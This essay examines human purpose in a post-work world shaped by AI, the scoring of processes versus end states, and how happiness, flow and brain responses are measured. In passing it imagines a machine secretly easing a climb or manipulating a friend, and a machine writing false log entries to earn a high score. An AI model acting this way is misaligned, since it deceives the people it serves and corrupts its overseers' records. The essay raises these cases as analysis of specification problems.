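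The evidence doesn't settle whether Danaher is right that people would be better off without work. Marinescu cites research showing that losing a job significantly raises mortality, which suggests that jobs do people some good. But someone who loses a job today also loses income while most of her neighbours keep theirs, so being without work could affect people quite differently in a world where nobody needed a job. Marinescu also reports that people in richer countries are less likely to find meaning or purpose in life, but warns that this is only a correlation. It still suggests that abundance won't produce a sense of purpose by itself.

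### Lederman on discovery, service and grief

Lederman feels the coming loss more keenly than Danaher does, and tries to identify it precisely. He grew up thinking of discovery as one of life's great prizes. But discoveries can run out. When Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912, he was devastated to find that Roald Amundsen had got there a month earlier. If machines reached every important idea first, nobody could lead a life of discovery, and if discovery is valuable in its own right, the loss might be irreparable.

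Lederman partly wishes that argument worked, but he rejects it. He says that if historians learned an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think Fleming's life was any worse. Fleming relieved a great deal of human suffering, and the alien did not. Lederman concludes that discoveries matter because of what they bring about, which may be the discoverer's joy, the understanding itself or the solution to a practical problem.

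The example supports a narrower conclusion. In it, Fleming is no longer the first to discover penicillin, but he still finds it without anyone telling him the answer. A scientist who could have asked a machine is in a different position. Working something out for oneself may matter even if someone else did it first, and Lederman's feelings suggest that it does. He expects people to go on understanding what machines discover, but he takes little comfort in this because he was trained to produce knowledge.

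Lederman thinks that service, unlike being first, is clearly good in itself. He defines service as work that meets other people's significant needs and wants, which includes the work of bankers as well as nurses. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, the manager of a robot factory promises to free everyone from labour, and his engineer replies that there was "something good in service". Lederman agrees, and thinks people would lose something valuable if machines met every important need.

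Some pessimists think that nothing could make up for this loss. Marx argued in his 1844 notebooks that people come to recognise themselves in others by producing what others need, and that they cannot fully realise their nature without doing so. Agatonović (2025) similarly objects that Bostrom's scenario leaves out how closely meaning and value in human life are connected to work.

Lederman replies that pessimists forget how bad most work is. He mentions Luo Huazhang, a former factory worker in Sichuan who couldn't find a job that left him time for himself. Luo quit, cycled to Tibet and back, and wrote a post called "Lying Flat is Justice", which became popular with overworked young people in China. Lederman also thinks it would be narcissistic to regret the end of other people's suffering because it left no chance to be a hero. He thinks much would remain, including love, friendship, new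 art, artificial projects and the work of shaping one's own character, which he says no machine can take away. Bostrom's plastic utopia makes that last claim doubtful, since a machine there might be able to edit a person's character to order.

Lederman thinks the loss would still be worth grieving. He was sad to read about William Shanks, who calculated pi to 707 digits by hand and got almost 200 of them wrong, but he didn't grieve for hand calculation. He found a closer comparison in the dying dialects of Val Camonica, a valley in the Italian Alps. They have words for chestnuts at every stage of preparation, and names for each hundred-yard stretch of the path to the summer pastures. Young people now drive up too fast to name the places. Yet even the old don't want to return to a time when they couldn't be sure of a meal. Lederman concludes that people can reasonably grieve for something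 while knowing that, on balance, it is good that it has gone.

The old villagers can compare both ways of life because they have lived them, but nobody has lived in a world without needed work, so Lederman's claim that love and art would outweigh the loss is less secure. Hammerton, a philosopher at Singapore Management University, raises a similar problem for Bostrom, who suggests that rich experiences might compensate for a loss of meaning but doesn't explain how to weigh one kind of value against another. On Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to produce something of value in the world, which people in utopia couldn't do. Bostrom answers that loving and appreciating the good might be enough for a meaningful life. Hammerton finds this plausible, but says that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend his theory of meaning against its rivals.

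### Doubts that purpose would run out

The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind in July, predicts that people will have too much meaning for the foreseeable future. He expects them to be "drenched in meaning" because they will have to rebuild every human institution around AI. The United States needed forty years to make the best use of electricity. Cowen expects AI to take less time, but he thinks predictions of a year or two are badly wrong. People who learn to use AI early will gain an advantage, so he expects many to work harder for years before they get more leisure. He is 64 and doubts he will live to see that leisure unless AI greatly extends his life.

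He also thinks that some work will keep its value because a person did it. An AI system may be better at logic, but it can't copy the meaning a love song gets from being sung by Taylor Swift, a woman in love. Cowen has acted on this prediction by writing less and making about two and a half times as many in-person appearances. Bostrom told Bi that priests, prostitutes and politicians might keep their jobs for a similar reason.

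Most of Cowen's argument concerns the transition, and it gives reason to doubt that the post-instrumental condition is close. He allows that people may end up playing the flute and petting sheep in some very distant future, but he says little about whether that would be a good life and doesn't show what would be worth doing then.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), doubts that any such world would stay solved. Once an AI system can copy itself and pass on its traits, its descendants may multiply until they compete for energy and space. Even a civilisation expanding at nearly the speed of light has finite resources. Someone who wants to turn a mountain into candy may find that ten thousand superintelligences want to use it for something else. This world would have plenty of difficult and important things to strive for, but humans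 might not be able to help with any of them. Like Bostrom's rival yacht owners, they might want more but be unable to get it by working.

### If machines pursued the defences

These writers mostly treat machines as a source of shortcuts, which people can refuse when they want something to do. They say little about what would happen if a machine tried to provide the pleasure, activity or purpose itself. Bostrom comes close to the question when he recommends looking for an "optimal trajectory" instead of an optimal state, since an optimiser can search for trajectories too. Hammerton notes that AI systems could design challenges for people in Bostrom's utopia. Alexander imagines a superintelligent designer giving someone an improved version of Napoleon's life, with the right balance of enjoyment and difficulty.

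A system that aimed at artificial purpose could set the woman on Everest a goal just within her abilities. If she was about to give up, it could secretly make the next slope easier. If she was happiest when someone needed her, it could persuade a friend to ask for her help. She would have the effort and purpose that Bostrom describes, but the system would decide how hard she had to try and who needed her.

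## How a process can become a target

An optimiser can rank whole processes as well as outcomes. Valuing the journey more than the destination therefore doesn't by itself prevent a machine from optimising for what a person values, though it may make the task harder.

### Goals that are good to pursue

Yudkowsky argued for valuing whole histories in *High Challenge*, a December 2008 essay. It belongs to a series, listed in LessWrong's *Fun Theory*, on how to design a future people would enjoy living in. He begins with the prophecy that machines will do all the work and people will fill their time with wonderful computer games. But computer games take effort, so someone will write programs to help players who are stuck or bored. One programmer would then be making a game harder while another made it easier, so it would be simpler to make the game easy from the start. If people play to collect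 gold and experience points, an easier game gives them more per hour. The prophecy ends with a person looking forever at a screen that reads "YOU WIN". The parody game Progress Quest already comes close, since the player creates a hero and then just watches the computer fight the monsters.

Yudkowsky concludes that gold and points were the wrong target. He thinks the many goals that are finished once achieved cannot give meaning to a very long life, and that for that, people need goals that are good to pursue and not just good to satisfy. He also describes this as the difference between valuing "3D states", or how the world is arranged at one moment, and valuing "4D states", or what happens over a stretch of time. Setiya's distinction between telic and atelic activities is slightly different, since a race is telic because it has a finishing line but can still be good to run.

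He doesn't think the process always matters more than the result. A clever shortcut would be cheating in golf, but in medicine it counts as an invention. Suppose someone has spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer, learning a great deal and making friends, and an alien offers her one for thirty dollars. She should take it, because one patient's suffering outweighs all the fun of the search.

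Yudkowsky thinks the valuable process should involve doing things, rather than lying back and having pleasant experiences, because he doesn't want to become a happy blob. He wants to be a mind that solves problems. He notes that natural selection built minds to do this, but he doesn't rest his case on that, since human nature doesn't justify anything by itself. His position is reasonable for him, but it gives someone who would be content as a blob no reason to choose otherwise.

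For people who want activity, Yudkowsky asks for true effort, true victory and true experience. A runner must use her own skill and willpower, not press a button marked "Win". The other runners must be real, and she must have a real chance of losing. His concern is that an outside optimiser might have chosen her to win, not that physics might be deterministic. She must also be conscious, because an unconscious process that imitated the race trillions of times a second would be no substitute. He compares this to love, where it can matter to someone whether his beloved is a person or a convincing chatbot, even if he would never find out.

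These conditions are stricter than the advice to enjoy the journey. They also read rather like a first draft of instructions to a machine.

### Scoring the four climbs

Let s_0 be the state of the world when the woman sets out for Everest, a_0 the first action anyone takes, and s_T the state at the end. A score that looks only at the end state has the form

U(s_T)

and a score that looks at the whole trajectory has the form

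U(s_0, a_0, ..., s_T).

An end-state score must rate any two histories that end in the same state equally, while a trajectory score can rate them differently because one involved climbing and the other a helicopter. An end-state score is a trajectory score that depends only on the final state, so a machine can use either kind in the same way. It predicts the history each plan would produce, scores those histories and picks the plan whose history scores highest.

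Using trajectories as targets makes the search harder. A planner whose only target is the summit can plan from a particular ledge without recording how the woman reached it. If her effort so far matters, the planner has to record it, but it doesn't need her full history. It could keep a running count of the steps she took unaided and treat the count as part of the current state.

Suppose the machine chooses among the four ways up Everest, using an invented number for the burden of each in money, time and danger combined. The flight gets 1, the plain climb 6, the climb with hidden help 4 and the implant 1. The table shows the results when the machine subtracts these numbers from four different measures of value.

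| What the measure rewards | Flight | Plain climb | Helped climb | Implant | The machine picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being on the summit | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 0 − 1 = −1 | Flight |
| How it feels | 2 − 1 = 1 | 8 − 6 = 2 | 8 − 4 = 4 | 9 − 1 = 8 | Implant |
| Visible effort | 0 − 1 = −1 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 0 − 1 = −1 | Helped climb |
| Effort, less credit for hidden help | 0 − 1 = −1 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 2 − 4 = −2 | 0 − 1 = −1 | Plain climb |

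The flight wins on the first measure because it is the lowest-cost way to get her to the top. Someone disappointed by that result might reward the feeling of the climb instead, but then the implant wins. It scores 9 for feeling, against 8 for a real climb, because the device can leave out the worst night. It would still win if it scored 8. Rewarding effort rules out the implant, but the machine then picks the helped climb because the help is hidden and saves 2 units of cost. The machine leaves the woman to climb by herself only when the measure cuts the credit for a helped climb from 10 to 2.

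Adding the measures together makes little difference. After costs, summit, feeling and visible effort give the helped climb a total of 24 and the plain climb 22. Cutting the effort credit for hidden help reverses the order, to 16 and 22, because the cut is bigger than the saving in costs. If the helped climb got 9 for effort instead of 2, the machine would still choose it.

In the last row, the machine optimises for the climb itself, and this doesn't make the climb worse. So an optimiser can target a process without spoiling it, but someone had to notice each failure and add a clause to the measure to fix it.

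### Whether the list of clauses ends

A capable optimiser could search far more than four options. If the measure ignored help that made up less than a tenth of the woman's effort, the machine could supply just under a tenth. If the measure counted only help on the mountain, the machine could strengthen her legs while she slept in the month before the climb. Another clause could forbid that, but some help is acceptable. Nobody thinks climbers cheat when they wait for good weather or follow in a partner's footsteps.

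Whoever defines the measure therefore has to decide which part of the effort is the woman's own. Yudkowsky admits that a runner didn't design her own legs, so her strength isn't entirely her own. He suggests that a race between robot cars would be a purer contest between their designers. Readers objected that the designers hadn't designed their own brains either, and he replied that he had said "purer", not "pure". If there is no sharp line between the woman and her advantages, someone has to draw one by convention and decide where each new kind of help falls. Sporting bodies do this when they allow altitude training and ban certain drugs.

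People also want more than effort from a climb, or from a life. LessWrong's page on fun theory lists beauty, pleasure, love, company, learning and challenge, "and much more", and says that a future without almost any one of these would probably be very unpleasant. A programmer could leave something out of the target and not realise until a machine had produced a world without it.

The list may be finite, because the woman can often recognise a spoiled climb when someone describes it to her, and whatever her finite brain uses to judge must have a finite description. Programmers could train a machine on her verdicts about thousands of examples instead of writing that description themselves. But a finite list may still be too long to complete, and she may have no settled view about cases she has never imagined. The machine would also learn a proxy for her values, and proxies can fail in other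 ways.

Yudkowsky's condition about the outside optimiser is a special case. Suppose the measure rewards her success on the mountain only if no outside optimiser chose that she would succeed. A machine that picks a plan because it predicts she will reach the summit breaks this condition. It could give her a fair chance by choosing plans without regard to whether she succeeds, but however well it searches, it cannot guarantee her a success that meets the condition. The machine therefore cannot secure this one feature of the process, but it can aim at the rest, including the scenery, the company and how hard she has to try, as easily as before.

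### Whether her memories are enough

One objection is that end states already contain the past. The woman's memories are physical traces in her brain, so a complete description of the world at the end includes them. On this view, the machine doesn't need to score whole histories, because it can assess what she remembers as well as where she is.

The implant is a problem for this objection because it leaves her with the memory of a climb that never happened. A machine that scored memories would choose the implant. It would also fail to count a real climb if she hit her head on the way down and forgot the last three weeks, though she would still have climbed Everest.

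A more careful version would include bootprints, photographs and what her companions remember. Those traces would expose the implant unless the machine forged them too, but the helped climb leaves almost the same traces as the plain one. In principle the objection can go further. If the laws of physics allow someone to work out the whole past from a complete description of the present, then every difference between two histories shows up somewhere in their end states. A score over complete end states could then do anything a score over histories can, but it would effectively be a score over histories, and nobody could calculate it. In practice a programmer would add a log of what happened to the machine's description of the present. The log is useful only if its entries are true, and the machine may find that writing false ones is the easiest way to get a high score.

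### A formula that fits any behaviour

Another objection comes from the debate over whether advanced AI systems must pursue goals. The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that knowing a system acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function tells us very little about its behaviour. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* explains that, on his argument, even a creature that just twitches maximises some utility function. Shah was replying to a common view that a rational system must have consistent preferences, which make it act as if it were maximising expected utility, and that such a system would be dangerous.

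We can write the function after looking at the behaviour. At each step, it gives the creature 1 point for doing what it was going to do anyway and 0 for doing anything else. After a hundred steps of twitching, the creature has 100 points, the highest possible score. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the general point that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because some function rates that history above all others. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between consistent preferences and goals.

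The objection is correct that we learn little from climbing fitting the formula, since twitching fits it too. Being able to write U(s_0, a_0, ..., s_T) doesn't show that anyone could build a machine to aim at a good climb.

Scores over histories help to explain behaviour that otherwise looks foolish. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the apple she started with, three pence poorer. Philosophers call this a money pump. A climber also spends a lot of money and ends up back at home, but this isn't irrational if she wanted the climb. AI Impacts jokes that an airline could claim to have money-pumped its passengers. It suggests that even the twitching creature might have refined tastes and care about "whole delicate histories".

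A process becomes a target in a more interesting sense when a measure can guide a search. The function for the twitching creature can't do this, because whoever writes it must already know what the creature will do. An optimiser needs a measure that ranks histories before they happen, using information it can get. The invented scores for Everest meet this requirement in a small way, because someone fixed them in advance and any machine using them would make the same choices. Whether people could write a measure that worked as well for a real climb is partly an empirical question, which we can't settle from the formula.

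### States that disappear when someone aims at them

Some states, it seems, can't be targeted with any measure, however good, because trying to produce them prevents them. The Norwegian social theorist Elster (1983) uses the name "states that are essentially by-products" for states that can come about only as a by-product of actions with some other aim. In the chapter of that title in his book *Sour Grapes*, he gives the example of spontaneity, since a person who tries to be spontaneous isn't. In an article with the same title, he mentions the diarist who hopes that posterity will admire his unrivalled sincerity, and compares this to wanting to be well known as an anonymous donor.

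He describes two mistakes people make about such states. One is to try to bring them about because they are desirable. The other is to assume that someone who has achieved such a state set out to achieve it, when it is more likely a sign that she didn't.

The paradox of hedonism is a similar claim about pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version adds that people who are motivated to avoid pain get more of it. Joseph Butler gave the classic account in 1726. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradox of Hedonism*, he was arguing against psychological egoism, especially the version on which people only ever seek their own pleasure. He thought that much of our pleasure comes from getting things we want for other reasons, as a hungry person enjoys food, so someone who wanted only pleasure would have little to enjoy. This differs from the earlier explanation,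 which was that she can't lose herself in what she is doing.

Neither explanation rules out aiming at pleasure. Mill's advice was to aim at something else and let happiness come along the way. A person can follow this advice in order to be happy, as long as she then forgets that reason. Nguyen's striving players do much the same when they make themselves want to win so that they can enjoy the struggle. Elster considers a related reply, that some technology might bring about a by-product indirectly even if willpower can't. Alcohol, for example, can make people spontaneous, though not very reliably.

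Such states are easier still to produce when someone else aims at them. A person can't throw herself a surprise party, but her friends can throw one for her. A parent who wants a child to play freely can leave out some paints and go into the next room instead of ordering her to be spontaneous. Elster argues that people also defeat themselves when they try to produce these states in others by commanding them or by acting to impress. The parent avoids both mistakes by hiding the aim. Elster also discusses whether someone could get the intended effect by faking the unselfconscious behaviour that produces it. People who try this tend to give themselves away, but a capable machine could probably keep up the pretence for much longer.

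An optimiser could therefore make the woman on Everest absorbed in her climb, and happy because she is absorbed, without her ever thinking about happiness. It could also leave her with plenty of other things to want, as Butler's explanation requires. The risk is that she finds out, looks back on a cheerful evening at base camp, and wonders how much of it the optimiser had arranged.

A few by-products are different because nobody can arrange them. If a friend sends two people to the same café at the same time and lets them believe they met by chance, they will have all the pleasure of a chance meeting without having had one. Yudkowsky's unchosen victory is another example. A helper can give the woman the feeling of luck or spontaneity if that is all she wants, but can only stay out of the way if she wants something that nobody planned.

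### Promoting a value and respecting it

Philosophers distinguish promoting a value from respecting it. Someone who promotes honesty tries to bring about as much honesty as possible and would tell one lie to prevent five, while someone who respects honesty would refuse to lie even if that meant more lies overall. So far the machine on Everest has only promoted values, since it has counted hidden help as a bad feature of a climb and weighed it against everything else.

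Even when the machine gives weight to her own effort, other considerations can outweigh it. When the machine added up summit, feeling and effort and cut the credit for hidden help, the plain climb won by 22 to 16. Now suppose a storm raises the burden of the plain climb from 6 to 13, while the tiny machines under her boots keep the burden of the helped climb at 4. The machine has the same values and still counts her own effort in full, but the plain climb now scores 15 against 16, so it starts helping her in secret.

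A machine that respected her effort would follow a rule instead, such as never giving help she hasn't agreed to. It would first discard every history in which it broke the rule, then choose the best of the rest. The helped climb would be discarded, and the plain climb would win with 15, against 11 for the flight and 8 for the implant (assuming she had agreed to them). Almost anything can be written as a trajectory score, so a programmer could include the rule as a penalty too large for any improvement elsewhere to outweigh.

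The rule also applies to the machine's own conduct. Suppose a second machine is about to secretly help two other climbers, and the first machine could stop it only by secretly helping one climber itself. If the first machine promoted unaided climbing, it would help the one climber, because one spoiled climb is better than two, but if it respected unaided climbing, it would refuse.

Respecting a value is simpler to program in one way, because the programmer has to specify only what counts as interfering with a climb, not everything that makes one good. Even that list may be long, since the machine might have another machine firm up the snow, or persuade the woman to accept help she would otherwise have refused. The rule also doesn't ensure that the woman will have a good life or anything worth climbing. *Free to Optimize*, which Yudkowsky published two weeks after *High Challenge*, is about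 how much a powerful helper should leave to the people it helps.

Rules can also be too rigid. If the woman collapsed in the storm, most people would want the machine to save her whether or not she had agreed to it. Before setting out, she could allow a rescue but no help with the climbing. Or she could refuse rescue too, as people would in the zones Bostrom mentions where no machine would save them. The machine would then have to let her take a risk it could easily remove.

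## How experiences are measured and predicted

Optimising how a climb feels requires a way to measure the feeling as a number. Researchers mostly get such numbers by asking people or recording their brain activity, and they have built models that predict the answers and the recordings.

### Asking people how they feel

A questionnaire at the end of a trip measures what someone remembers. To get closer to the feeling, psychologists use experience sampling, repeatedly interrupting people during daily life to ask how they feel right now. *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues, 2014) notes that these ratings show how people react to recent events, and so differ from satisfaction with life as a whole.

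People can remember an experience as better or worse than it felt at the time. According to the peak–end rule, how they remember an episode depends mostly on its most intense moment and its end. Patients remember a painful medical procedure as less unpleasant when doctors prolong it with a milder stretch at the end, although the extra minutes also hurt. Suppose the woman on Everest uses her phone to rate how she feels out of ten, five times a day. She might average 3 on the mountain and still remember the expedition, years later, as a 9. A machine might therefore keep her at home if it were optimising her daily ratings, but send her up the mountain if it were optimising her memory of the expedition.

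Ratings also leave a lot out. A cup of tea and the view from a ridge can both get a 7, though they are very different experiences. People use scales differently too. In a repeat of Rutledge's experiment, one participant's ratings hardly changed, which could mean that he felt little or that he avoids extreme answers. Answering a question also takes attention, so a climber absorbed in a wall of ice has to interrupt that absorption to report it.

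### An equation for momentary happiness

Rutledge and colleagues studied how separate events add up to a mood. They scanned the brains of 26 people while each made 150 choices between a guaranteed sum of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, the participants moved a cursor along a line to show how happy they were at that moment. On average their money grew from £20 to £28.51, but they ended up no happier than they began. Their ratings still typically moved by about 17 points out of 100 during the task, for prizes of £3 at most.

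The equation that fitted these ratings best was

Happiness(t) = w0 + w1 Σ γ^(t−j) CR_j + w2 Σ γ^(t−j) EV_j + w3 Σ γ^(t−j) RPE_j

where each sum runs over every trial j up to the present one, t. CR_j is the certain reward, if the player took it. If she gambled instead, EV_j is the gamble's expected value, meaning its average payout, and RPE_j is the reward prediction error, the difference between what the gamble paid and that average. In plain terms, it is the size of the surprise. The weights w1, w2 and w3 set how much each of these matters, and w0 is her baseline. The forgetting factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes older trials count for less.

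*Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with 50 people and reported average values for the equation's parameters. On a scale from 0 to 1, the baseline was 0.60, the weights were 0.14, 0.06 and 0.15 per euro, and the forgetting factor was 0.81. Suppose a player on her first trial can take €0.15 or choose a gamble that pays either €0.40 or nothing. The gamble's expected value is €0.20. If she gambles and wins, she gets €0.20 more than expected, and her predicted happiness is 0.60 + 0.06 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.642.

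| What happens | Expected value | Surprise | Predicted happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes the certain €0.15 | none | none | 0.621 |
| She could win €0.40 or nothing, and wins | €0.20 | +€0.20 | 0.642 |
| She could win €0.40 or nothing, and gets nothing | €0.20 | −€0.20 | 0.582 |
| She could lose €0.40 or nothing, and loses nothing | −€0.20 | +€0.20 | 0.618 |

In the last two rows she ends up with the same amount of money, but she is disappointed in one and relieved in the other. The option that pays more can also add less to her predicted happiness. On average, the gamble on €0.40 pays €0.05 more than the certain sum but adds only 0.012 to her predicted happiness, compared with 0.021 for the certain sum. A machine that used these weights to keep her happy would therefore choose the certain sum, and she would earn €0.05 less on average.

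The effect of the win fades to about 35 per cent of its initial size after five trials. With the forgetting factor of 0.61 that the original experiment found on average, it would fade to 8 per cent.

On average, the equation explained 47 per cent of the variation in a person's ratings in the original experiment and 54 per cent in the repeat. These figures somewhat overstate how well it predicts ratings, because the researchers chose each person's weights to fit the same ratings. Rutledge and colleagues also applied the weights from the scanner experiment to two more laboratory groups, of 22 and 21 people, and to 18,420 users of a phone app. The median fit was lower, though above 23 per cent in all three. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* adds a term for slow drift in mood. The extended equation explained between 64 and 69 per cent of the variation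 in three sets of data and 47 per cent in a clinical set.

People differ in which equation fits them best, as well as in the weights within it. When Vanhasbroeck and colleagues compared nine equations, the original was best for only about a quarter of participants, and one with no term for surprise was best for a fifth.

Later experiments also changed which surprises were thought to raise happiness. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, used a task in which the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. Happiness depended on surprises about whether a reward came, which helped people learn the task, but not on surprises about its size. Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016), in *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, found that unequal outcomes lowered average happiness even when they favoured the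 person rating their own happiness.

The original paper suggests a practical use for the equation in announcing flight delays. If an airline warns passengers of a 50 per cent chance of a six-hour delay and then announces a one-hour delay, the equation predicts that the average passenger will be happier overall than with no news at all, despite still losing an hour. But this prediction extrapolates from small bets with known odds. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues caution that real decisions rarely include an option with a certain outcome. An experience such as a day on a mountain also doesn't divide into trials.

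### An equation for absorption

Much of what people enjoy in climbing or chess is absorption in the task, which psychologists call flow. Melnikoff, Carlson and Stillman (2022), in *A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow*, propose that flow depends on how much the means tell a person about the end. Let M be something she brings about in pursuit of a goal, such as hitting a bullseye, and let E be the outcome, such as winning a prize. The quantity they use is the mutual information between the two:

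I(M;E) = H(E) − H(E|M)

H(E) is her uncertainty about the outcome before she knows whether she hit the bullseye, and H(E|M) is the uncertainty that remains once she knows. Both are in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

Most of the experiments used a computer game in which a grey tile appears and the player has to press the spacebar before it vanishes. If she succeeds half the time, and a hit brings a jackpot 90 per cent of the time while a miss brings one 10 per cent of the time, she starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about whether she will get a jackpot. Seeing whether she hit or missed removes 0.53 bits of it. If a hit always brings a jackpot and a miss never does, seeing the result removes the whole bit. If her chance of a jackpot is the same either way, the result removes no uncertainty, and the theory predicts that the game will be dull.

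In the first two experiments, with 365 and 249 people, players reported more flow in versions of the game with more mutual information, and at least in the second they also reacted faster. The third experiment tested a less obvious prediction. A hit always won ten cents, while a miss cost two cents every time in one version, nothing in another, and two cents half the time in a third. The mixed version had the most mutual information, 1.5 bits compared with 1 bit in each of the others. Players found it the most absorbing, even though misses cost them more than in the version without penalties.

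The fourth experiment compared players with people who only watched, using 941 participants in total. Mutual information predicted flow for the players but not for the watchers, as the theory requires, because watchers don't cause the outcomes. In the last experiment, 397 people reported more flow in rock, paper, scissors (1.58 bits) than in a guessing game called odds and evens (1 bit). The results for enjoyment were less reliable than those for flow and depended more on how the researchers processed the data.

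The players had less influence on the tile game than they thought. The tile stayed on the screen for either 250 milliseconds, which is too short for almost anyone to hit it, or 750, which makes it easy. The players felt that they had just made it or just missed, but the researchers had already decided how often they would hit. The game was a small, real version of the helped climb, and the players still became absorbed in it.

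Flow measured this way differs from the value Hurka finds in difficulty. He sees little worth in playing rock, paper, scissors, which did well on this measure, and Melnikoff and colleagues use slot machines as an example of an activity with very high mutual information. They also say I(M;E) is probably not the only source of flow. Another problem is that M and E depend on how the person thinks about what she is doing. A climber could treat the next step, the next camp or the whole ascent as her means, and the equation would give a different result for each. It works best for games in which the designer has made the means and the end obvious.

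### Predicting brain activity

Both equations predict what people report. Brain-encoding models instead predict activity in someone's brain from the picture, film or text in front of them.

To build a model that predicts brain activity, researchers first record people's brains while they look or listen. They usually use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen and so reflects neurons' firing only slowly and indirectly. They then run the same material through an AI model and record its internal activations, which serve as a detailed numerical description of the material. Finally, they fit a formula that turns this description into predicted activity at each point in the brain, and test it on material not used in the fitting. In *NEvo*, for example, Tang, Salehi and colleagues (2026) take their description from a video model and fit a separate regression for each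 voxel, a tiny block of the scan. They describe the predictions of such models as accurate but imperfect.

The 2025 Algonauts competition gives a good idea of how imperfect predictions of brain activity are. More than 260 teams tried to predict how four people's brains would respond to films. *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) won with a system that combines separate AI models for text, sound and video. Its training data came from the same four people, who had each spent over 80 hours in a scanner watching six seasons of *Friends* and four films. The system predicts activity in each of 1,000 brain regions every 1.49 seconds.

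The judges scored each prediction by its correlation with the real recording, where 1 is a perfect match in the pattern of rises and falls and 0 is no relation. TRIBE averaged 0.32 on a new season of *Friends* and 0.21 on unfamiliar films, including 0.26 for *Pulp Fiction* and 0.17 for a silent Charlie Chaplin film. For individual people, its average on the unfamiliar films ranged from 0.17 to 0.24. The runner-up also averaged 0.21 on those films, and *Insights from the Algonauts 2025 Winners* (2025) reports that all the teams used the same general strategy, so the scores probably reflect the method more than the work of one laboratory.

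A correlation of 0.21 accounts for less than 5 per cent of the variation in a recording, but much of the variation in a recording is noise. Someone who watches the same film twice produces two different recordings, and no model could predict the difference from the film. D'Ascoli and colleagues divided their correlations by the highest the noise would allow and got an average of 0.54, with results close to the limit in areas that process sound and language. They describe this as 54 per cent of the explainable variance, but the share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so the figure should be nearer 30 per cent. Accuracy was still rising as they added recordings, which suggests that larger datasets will improve it.

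In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) used a much larger dataset, training TRIBE v2 on more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people. The model can predict responses for people it has no recordings of. The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts to images* reports that its predictions often matched the typical brain response better than any single person's scan did. This can happen because a single scan contains noise and one person's peculiarities, and averaging removes most of both. The result is therefore stronger evidence about people in general than about an individual such as the woman on Everest.

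Brain responses to pictures can differ between people in specific ways. *NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) used separate encoding models for eight people to predict which photographs would most excite the region that responds to faces. The top photographs included young children for two of the eight, while most of those for another person showed groups of adults interacting. The differences between people were clear for faces and bodies but harder to identify in a small visual area where the models were less accurate. Researchers can also run such a model in reverse to generate pictures intended to produce a chosen brain response.

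These models also miss some things for everyone. To save computing power, TRIBE averages its description of each video clip over the whole frame. This discards information about where things are, such as whether a climber is on the left or the right of the screen, which a viewer notices at once. *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) points out that the original tests of TRIBE v2 covered faces, places, bodies, words and language, but not the brain's maps of the visual field and of sound frequency, or its response to motion. According to The Goan's newspaper column *Predicting the brain is not understanding it*, the model's developers acknowledge that it treats the brain as a passive observer. People are less passive when they climb Everest than when they watch a film of it in a scanner.

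### Predicting a feeling and knowing it

A model that predicts brain activity doesn't necessarily predict what people will report. TRIBE can predict how a viewer's brain responds to *Pulp Fiction*, but not whether she likes it. Rutledge and colleagues partly connected the two. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward, correlated with higher happiness ratings a little later, and activity in part of the insula at the moment of the question correlated with the rating. But their test found no significant evidence that the striatal activity explained how wins and losses affected happiness. Researchers can only learn which brain activity accompanies happiness by asking people how happy they are, so a brain measure inherits many of the faults of ratings.

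Predicting both perfectly might still not amount to knowing what the climb was like for her. In "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that a creature is conscious only if there is something it is like to be that creature. Bats find their way by echolocation, and a scientist could learn everything about the mechanism without learning what it is like to perceive that way. Nagel thought this applied to experience in general, because science makes a description more objective by relying less on any particular point of view. A Martian who could not see could still understand lightning, but an experience is how things are from a point of view, so a description that leaves out the point of view leaves out the experience. He concluded that nobody yet understands how the mind could be physical, not that it is non-physical.

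Frank Jackson argued in "Epiphenomenal Qualia" (1982) that some facts are not physical. He imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. If she does learn a new fact, it cannot be a physical one, because she already knew all of those.

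Many philosophers reject that conclusion, and Jackson himself later gave it up. David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that Mary gains an ability, such as imagining red, rather than a new fact. Others say she comes to know an old fact in a new way. Daniel Dennett thought she would learn nothing, and that we only believe otherwise because we can't picture what knowing every physical fact would be like. All of these replies except Dennett's accept that Mary lacked something in the room that more reading would not have supplied.

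This does little to stop an optimiser from targeting experiences. From her black-and-white room, Mary could predict which red each customer of a paint shop would choose, what he would say about it and what would happen in his visual cortex, and use those predictions to please him. A machine that aimed at the woman's enjoyment of Everest would be in Mary's position, unless it simulated the woman in such detail that the simulation had experiences too. It would need a reliable link between its measurements and the woman's enjoyment, but it would not need to know what enjoyment is like.

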